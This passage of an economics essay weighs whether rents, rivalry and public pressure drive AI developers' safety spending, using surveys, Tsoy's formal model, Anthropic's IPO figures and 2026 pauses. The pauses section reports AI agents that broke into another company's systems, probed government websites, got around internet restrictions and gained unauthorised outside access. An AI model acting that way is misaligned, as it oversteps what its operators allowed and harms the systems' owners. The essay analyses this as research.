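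Competition improves quality only if customers want it and can recognise it. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers in July 2026. Of those at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 78 percent called accuracy very important in deciding whether to keep or change an AI platform. Security, privacy and data handling came next at 75 percent, followed by legal, risk and compliance requirements at 73 percent. Total cost ranked eighth of 12 factors, at 52 percent. Among companies of this size that had changed their AI set-up in the past year, 48 percent gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason and 22 percent gave lower cost.

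The managers were describing their preferences, so the survey doesn't show how much extra their companies would pay. They were also thinking of their own data and legal exposure. A company can care a lot about whether a chatbot leaks its files and little about whether the same model helps a stranger plan an attack. A 2024 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures doesn't separate these two concerns. It found that 46 percent of organisations cited "security and safety considerations" when they changed models, slightly more than the 44 percent that cited price (quoted in Willison, 2024).

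Anthropic seems to have gained business customers partly because it presents itself as a cautious developer. Kahn (2025) interviewed some of them for *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* and reports that the company's focus on safety reassured corporate buyers, though its models' coding ability was clearly another reason. Fortune (2026) contrasts the company with airlines, which learned not to talk about safety because the word reminds passengers of crashes. Anthropic's warnings, however, appealed to engineers, safety researchers, investors and business buyers.

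Market shares can't show how much safety contributed. Kahn cites a Menlo Ventures survey that put Anthropic at 32 percent of business use in mid-2025 and OpenAI at 25 percent. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the figures. In a survey of large companies by another investment firm, a16z, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI had about 56 percent of spending on AI models, and Anthropic was expected to reach about 18 percent in 2026. Even if analysts agreed on the shares, they would still have to separate the effect of safety from that of better coding.

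Buyers also struggle to tell which model is safer. Developers publish model cards, which describe a new model and its test results, but CNAS says each developer writes them differently and mainly for technical readers. Outside evaluators also write mostly for researchers. Buyers may therefore choose a riskier product than they wanted, or buy nothing.

Trying the product is unlikely to reveal rare failures either. If a model fails dangerously once in 1,000 uses, a customer who tries it 100 times has a 90 percent chance of seeing no dangerous failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when a model scores 99.9 percent on a safety test, we learn more from the 0.1 percent of cases it failed than from the score. Competition for business customers is therefore more likely to reduce everyday errors than rare disasters.

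CNAS expects consumers to demand less safety than businesses do, because consumers rarely bear the wider costs of misuse. Governments bear more of those costs, but they may press developers to loosen safeguards for military or police work. Some large insurers have begun to exclude AI from their general liability policies. This leaves businesses with more of the loss from an accident, so they may demand safer products or avoid AI.

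### A developer and its competing clients

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how much safety business customers would pay for when accidents cost them money. One developer supplies a language model to several competing companies. For instance, a travel agency's chatbot might sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The developer decides how much safety training data to collect, then bargains with each company over a fee. Each company may add its own safety data before they compete for customers.

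Using the model lowers a client's costs, but accidents add to them:

cost per sale = a + b ÷ (safety data)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the accident cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly more data reduces it. If β is 1, doubling the data halves this accident cost. The amount of safety data behind a client's product is k + n^ρ, where k is the client's own data and n is the developer's. ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the developer's general data fits each client's work less well than the client's own.

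The table assumes that β is 1, that the clients' products are close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), and that the clients add at least some data of their own. Its figures follow from Tsoy's formulas, scaled so that the safety data behind each product equals 100 when two clients compete.

| Number of clients | Safety data that competing clients choose | Amount that maximises industry profit | Amount that maximises profit plus customers' gains |
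|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 3 | 92 | 60 | 91 |
| 5 | 80 | 42 | 73 |
| 10 | 62 | 24 | 53 |

Competing clients buy more safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because a client with fewer accidents can take customers from the others. With two clients, 40% of what one gains this way comes out of the other's profit. With ten clients, 86% comes out of the others' profits.

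However, each client spends less as the number of clients grows, because it makes fewer sales and the same data prevents fewer of its accidents. Competition among clients therefore raises safety spending above what the industry as a whole would choose, but adding more clients does not make each product safer. The amounts in the last column leave out the harm accidents do to customers, so the best level of spending for society could be higher.

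The developer may invest too little because it receives only part of what its data is worth to clients. If it gets half of the gains from each deal through a fixed subscription and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. A fee for each unit of text processed makes this worse because it raises the cost of each sale, and so costs the client more than it earns the developer. With two clients, the developer then collects about 18 percent of the best amount.

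This shortfall makes safety more expensive, but it does not make the final products less safe as long as clients add their own data, because the clients fill the gap exactly. If there are many clients, the developer's data may be enough that they add none. Safety then depends on the developer alone, and the developer invests more as the number of clients grows. If the clients compete hard enough, the developer can invest more than would maximise industry profit.

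Tsoy's result on rival developers contradicts the franchise-value hypothesis. When another developer could serve the same clients, the clients can bargain for lower fees, but a safer model still adds as much to their profits. The developer's rents therefore fall while its safety investment stays the same. This assumes that switching developers is costly. Otherwise, fees fall until developers earn nothing from their clients and leave the market. Clients that use a free downloadable model generally end up with less safety data, because nobody supplies the shared part of that data.

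In the model, a law that shifts part of the clients' existing liability to the developer also leaves safety unchanged, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost. New liability raises investment in safety if safety training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost makes the whole business less profitable, and investment may fall. A required minimum level of safety never reduces investment, but a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market or make clients give up AI.

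Tsoy models frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer as developers collect more data, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The model assumes that more data never makes the product less useful. Clients pay for safety because they lose customers or get fined after accidents. A travel agency would pay to stop its chatbot from misquoting the law, but it would lose almost nothing if the same model helped someone spread a disease.

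### Safety research that rivals can use

A developer's safety data helps all of its clients, but published research can help its rivals too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI systems to develop training methods that address ten known kinds of misbehaviour. Any developer can try these methods.

Suppose a safety method costs 30 to develop and would save the whole industry 80, divided equally among its developers. With two developers, each saves 40, so either would pay for it alone. With four, each saves only 20, so none would, although together they would gain 50. More rivals mean less research in this case, even if every developer remains equally cautious.

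A developer has a selfish reason to publish safety research if a disaster at another developer would also destroy its own franchise. Suppose that each of four developers has a 3 percent chance of causing a disaster that would destroy all four franchises, each worth 1,000. One developer spends 30 to invent a method that lowers this chance to 2 percent for any developer that uses it. Keeping the method secret reduces the inventor's expected loss by about 10, while publishing it reduces that loss by about 40 if all four use it. Publishing can therefore make the research worth its cost to the inventor, though each developer would still prefer that another one paid for it.

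Some safety research also improves the product, which gives developers a commercial reason to fund it and perhaps to keep it secret. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers use those comparisons to train the model. Tsoy counts this as a way to make models safer, but developers also use it to make them better at following instructions. If all safety research worked this way, competition to build better products would also make them safer.

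*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, finds that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. Training aimed directly at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvements alone would predict. This suggests that developers who only make their agents more capable would miss much of the possible gain in safety.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of four safety tests for AI agents, gives another reason for doubt. Its composite score correlated at +0.60 with how often models completed ordinary tasks, but at −0.41 with a measure of how well they avoided misaligned behaviour. After controlling for general ability, one test of whether agents refuse harmful requests predicted resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards quite well (+0.72). But those two measures overlap, and the same test was a poor predictor of misaligned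 behaviour (+0.13). A developer could therefore do well on a safety test that customers know about without its models being safer in other ways.

It is also unclear how often safety work makes a product worse. *Automated Researchers* checked that its methods preserved mathematical skill, college-level knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, but acknowledges that they may harm abilities it did not measure. If they do, rivals that skip the methods would have better products.

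### What each activity predicts

The table combines these answers with the evidence from banks, other industries and models of races. In the table, "rising rents" means higher profits that every developer expects to keep, not a larger prize for winning the race.

| Activity | Class | If rents rise | If rivals multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Both: risk control for rare dangers, product quality for common faults | More, up to what the developer itself could lose | Less testing for rare dangers if it delays release, more for faults that customers notice |
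| Security of model weights | Risk control | More, because there is more to steal | Less at each developer, while thieves have more targets |
| Containment of agents | Both: product quality on customers' systems, risk control in the developer's own work | More, if an escape could cost the developer its business | Better on customers' systems, weaker elsewhere |
| Refusals and misuse filters | Both: risk control for outsiders, product quality for some business clients | Unclear, since filters can prevent a scandal but also drive users away | Looser for users who can switch, unless a business client wants them |
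| Training for reliability and honesty | Product quality | Little change, except at developers short of cash | Better if buyers can judge it, unchanged in Tsoy's model |
| Interpretability and alignment research | Both: research, and risk control if it prevents a disaster | More only if it protects or adds to those rents | Less if all rivals share the benefit, more if the inventor gains an edge |
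| Delaying a release | Risk control | Longer delays | Usually shorter delays |

When an activity belongs to two classes, the predicted effect of competition depends on who would suffer from a failure. A bank may require its website chatbot to refuse to give investment advice, and a developer that ignored this would lose the contract. But the bank has little reason to check whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack on somebody else. More competition for the bank's business could therefore make the first kind of refusal stricter without affecting the second. Competition for ordinary users could weaken both, much as New York's garages passed slightly more cars when they had more rivals nearby.

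Honesty is the most doubtful case of product quality. Competition should make models more honest when customers want the truth, as a company does when it uses a model to check its accounts. But if customers would rather hear good news, competition could make models less honest, much as credit ratings became less accurate when a third agency gained business.

A developer's total safety budget could change little even when the mix of spending changes a lot. Suppose that, out of a budget of 100, it spends 60 on reliability, 20 on guarding its weights and 20 on alignment research. In response to new rivals, it raises reliability spending to 70 and cuts alignment research to 5. The total falls only to 95, but spending on alignment research, which mainly protects other people, falls by three quarters.

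## Profits, rivalry and restraint at AI developers since 2025

Most of the predictions about AI safety spending depend on whether a developer's rents are rising and how many rivals it has. Whether developers earn rents at all is hard to tell. Many companies sell similar models at falling prices and none stays ahead for long, yet investors value at least one of them at more than $1 trillion.

### Falling prices and rising revenue

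Korinek and Vipra (2024) describe in *Concentrating Intelligence* how quickly OpenAI's lead disappeared. In September 2023 its GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had beaten the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers. The top two models were so close that people would prefer the higher-ranked one only about 55 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

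Many observers thought at the time that developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Korinek and Vipra compare this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling nearly identical products undercut one another until the price only covers the cost of producing one more unit. Such a firm has no rents to protect, so under the franchise-value hypothesis it has no reason to be careful.

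According to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers offering language models grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best quality available at some price rose from 2 to 8, and a developer typically keeps that position for only a few months. Free downloadable models add to the competitive pressure, and CNAS expects one to match a new model within months.

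Falling prices don't reduce margins if costs fall faster. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later. Revenue grew from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion over the same period, even as the number of rivals grew.

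The table combines figures from Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) with the third-quarter adjusted margin from thezvi. The first-quarter revenue and operating result are calculated by subtraction. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and charitable gifts.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($bn) | Operating result ($bn) | Operating margin | Adjusted operating margin |
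|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | −1.7 | −35% | −13% |
| April to June | 11.6 | +1.0 | +8% | +19% |
| July to September | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% | +11% |

Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, but about $94 billion of that was an accounting charge that rose with the company's valuation. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the third-quarter operating loss to computing power rented at short notice.

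An AI developer's operating margin is a poor measure of its economic rent. Anthropic could report a large profit for a few months if it stopped training new models, but customers would leave once rivals overtook it. Most of its spending on the next model is therefore a cost of keeping its existing revenue.

Some of the industry's rents probably go to its suppliers instead. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia sold 90 percent of the specialised chips used for AI in 2023, and that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud computing market. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. These suppliers look more like banks in protected markets than the model developers do.

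Developers might still gain market power later. The OECD expects the risks to competition to grow, because the leaders have the most computing power and data and may use their own models to build better ones. It also thinks security worries could lead customers to buy a model and its security tools together, which would make switching harder. For now, about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage and can cut their spending quickly. Tsoy's result that rival developers don't reduce safety investment assumes that switching is costly, so it may not hold for these customers.

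### What investors are paying for

Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 18, 2026, at $83 each. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares and options promised to staff, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash at the end of September and raised about $105 billion more through the listing and a private sale of shares. Subtracting this cash from the $1.1 trillion leaves roughly $860 billion, which is what investors were paying for future rents if we ignore the company's equipment and debts.

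At the 10 percent discount rate used for the first firm in the introduction, $860 billion is the present value of $86 billion a year for ever. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $1.3 billion. Investors are therefore paying for future profits, some of which will go to whichever developer pulls ahead.

Anthropic's incentive to take risks depends on how much of the $860 billion is franchise and how much is prize. Suppose that $700 billion comes from business it would keep even if a rival moved ahead, and $160 billion from an even chance of winning a $320 billion prize. The earlier shortcut, which raised the chance of winning to 60 percent but created a 10 percent risk of closure, would lower the company's value to about $803 billion, so it would refuse. Now suppose that only $160 billion is secure and $700 billion comes from an even chance of winning $1.4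 trillion. The shortcut would raise the company's value to $900 billion, so it would accept. The share price before the decision is the same in both cases, so it can't show which one applies. Keeley's q had a similar flaw, because it could not distinguish a valuable charter from valuable deposit insurance.

The share price also moves too much to measure franchise value over short periods. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of seeing some of its finances (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs*, 2026). On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company's market value fell by about $190 billion that day, but its level of care surely didn't change by a corresponding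 amount.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that a later filing put the total at $900.9 billion, with much of it running to 2045. Many of these commitments, like a bank's deposits, fall due however badly the business does. A developer whose revenue stalled could start betting on a breakthrough, as the insolvent thrifts did. Anthropic isn't close to that point, since its cash is more than three times the first year's bill.

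Google and Meta earn most of their money from businesses other than AI models, so a disaster with one of their models could threaten rents they already have. If the franchise-value hypothesis applied directly to AI, they would be the most careful developers.

Any developer's franchise value also depends partly on how careful its rivals are. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic tells investors a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. No developer can remove that risk by being careful itself, so each has a selfish reason to want rules that bind the others.

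### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for its most dangerous models. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to relax these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards would have to remain stronger than the other developer's.

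Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI's clause resembles the version of Polborn's race model in which the least careful player determines the risk. That version fits misuse better than loss of control. Anthropic's clause resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader is only as safe as its lead allows.

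Both clauses seem to reflect fear of losing a race, but the franchise-value hypothesis also predicts them. A rival that moves ahead takes customers, which lowers the value of the developer's franchise and so weakens its reason to be careful. To separate the two explanations, we would need a case in which a rival built a better model without taking sales, or took sales without a better model.

According to Financial Express, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, and that some competitors for computing power have far greater financial resources. thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. A company that believed this would expect to lose a lot from a long pause, however profitable its current products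 were.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

Some developers did slow down. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. It also held back its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September it announced a wider pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume only when confident in new safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model that was planned for release in October and had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

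The Associated Press linked the September pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got around a restriction on its internet access during training. The first explanation would suggest political pressure, and the second a fear of losing control of the models. OpenAI was under heavy public scrutiny by then, so both may have played a part.

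The shelved release is more consistent with fear of losing the franchise than the August pause is, because the problem appeared in the company's own tests. It is also consistent with the ordinary commercial reasons for holding back any faulty product, since a business that gives an agent access to its files will not want one that exceeds its instructions.

None of this rules out a race. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of a lab's payoff, so a two-week pause lowers the payoff by about 1.4 percent. A lab that cared only about its own payoff would pause if that made it more than 1.4 percent likelier to avoid a catastrophe. Gan's figures are illustrative, but they suggest that short pauses are weak evidence about motives. A six-month pause while rivals kept going would be much stronger evidence.

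In August, Anthropic announced the suspension of some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training after its models gained access to outside systems without permission. The company blamed a badly configured testing environment and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight, according to The Indian Express. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October. That demand came too late to have caused the suspension, though the company may have expected regulators to take an interest.

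Anthropic delayed the start of training for an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. This is the closest parallel to a bank protecting its franchise, because the company expects to sell what thieves would take. But a thief could also pass the model to a competitor, so a developer worried mainly about the race would have the same reason to delay. The delay shows that a developer will give up a month to protect its own property, but not that it would do the same to protect other people.

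Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns, and implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. Meta has large advertising profits to protect and can afford to wait, which fits the hypothesis. But Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while others were calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and an example of voluntary care helps the case against one.

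### Calls to slow down together

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research (quoted in Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Amodei also presented Anthropic as proof that a company can "build carefully and succeed commercially" (quoted in Observer).

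Anthropic has not promised to slow down alone. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other developers do, but the rest of its plan requires the whole industry to take part. Labs in Gan's model behave this way, and it fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' account of executives who call for regulation while racing.

Concern for Anthropic's franchise value could also explain the essay, since the company expects an accident at any developer to hurt it. So could a wish to reassure politicians and customers shortly before selling shares. Investors, however, push against restraint. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking them "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

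On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a firmer promise that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." In the same message, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports, he said that the listing had strengthened the company's finances and so its resolve. The argument that rich firms can afford to be careful is less convincing for Anthropic than for a small airline, because Anthropic already had more than $130 billion before the listing, so lack of cash was not what stopped it from slowing down.

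Anthropic's ownership makes the promise somewhat more believable. Its *Form S-1* (2026) explains that the law requires the company to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The seven founders control 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, so outside shareholders can't force it to hurry. But thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and the founders still have to pay for computing power.

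The White House accord of September 29 is the clearest case of government involvement, though Gan expects its voluntary controls and audits to do little to slow the race. A company might sign because it feared stricter laws or because it had already decided to adopt the controls.

The table lists observations that would favour one motive over the others.

| Conduct | Fear of losing a franchise | Fear of losing the race | Pressure from governments and the public |
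|---|---|---|---|
| Policies that depend on rivals | The company loosens them when it loses customers, even to a model no better than its own | The company loosens them when a rival has a better model, even if sales hold up | The company tightens them when lawmakers threaten to act |
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | OpenAI also stops over problems that outsiders have not heard about | OpenAI resumes early when a rival releases a better model | OpenAI stops only after bad publicity and resumes when attention fades |
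| Anthropic's delay to improve security | Anthropic also guards older models that still earn money | Anthropic guards only the models that would help a rival catch up | Anthropic does no more than officials ask |
| Meta's delay | Meta waits longest where a failure would damage its advertising business | Meta releases the model as soon as a rival's appears | Meta stops delaying models once talk of new rules dies down |
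| Calls for a common pace | The company also slows down alone when its own models become more dangerous | The company slows down only if its rivals do | The company stops calling for a slowdown when politicians lose interest |

Some of these observations may become possible as more incidents occur. So far there have been too few, and most happened within the same three months.

### What the safety budgets would have to show

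A proper test would compare developers' safety spending before and after a change in their rents or rivals, but no available measure allows this. Anthropic's prospectus reports its computing costs and its number of employees, 5,300 at the end of September, but neither figure separates safety from other work. The same chips can train a more capable model or test a dangerous one, and someone who makes a model more reliable may be doing both safety work and product development.

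The best-known comparison of developers is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Its reviewers grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety policies and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, while Meta received a D. A simple version of the franchise-value hypothesis predicts the opposite, since Meta was very profitable and the other two were losing money. But the grades reward companies for publishing their practices and do not measure spending. Anthropic's high grade may also have more to do with its founders, who left OpenAI partly over its direction, than with its finances.

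The International AI Safety Report, a review of research by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses what AI systems can do, what risks they create and how well safeguards work. It does not track what each developer spends on safety, so it cannot show whether richer or more secure developers spend more.

Even with good budget figures, researchers would need a change in profits that had nothing to do with safety. Corbae and Levine had one in the opening of state borders to out-of-state banks. Anthropic's third quarter, when the bill for short-term computing power turned a profit into a loss, is a weak candidate. The company chose to rent that capacity and had plenty of cash, so it had little reason to cut safety spending.

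Staff could also make a developer careful, whatever its profits. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that employees who joined for its safety mission may leave if they feel it has abandoned that mission. A company with little franchise value could therefore still lose staff by cutting safety work. Researchers who compared only profits and spending would miss this effect.

Anthropic has published the closest thing to an estimate of what caution costs an AI developer. It estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. That is more than its operating loss of $1.3 billion over the same period. The company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so stricter enforcement could reduce its revenue, as The Indian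 Express points out. Some of the violations concern only commercial terms, so not all of them are dangerous.

Anthropic expects the share to fall as enforcement improves. If it published the share every quarter, researchers could see whether enforcement weakens when margins shrink or a rival pulls ahead. They would also need to know how many customers were trying to break the rules, because the share could fall due to better enforcement, fewer violators or less effort to find them.
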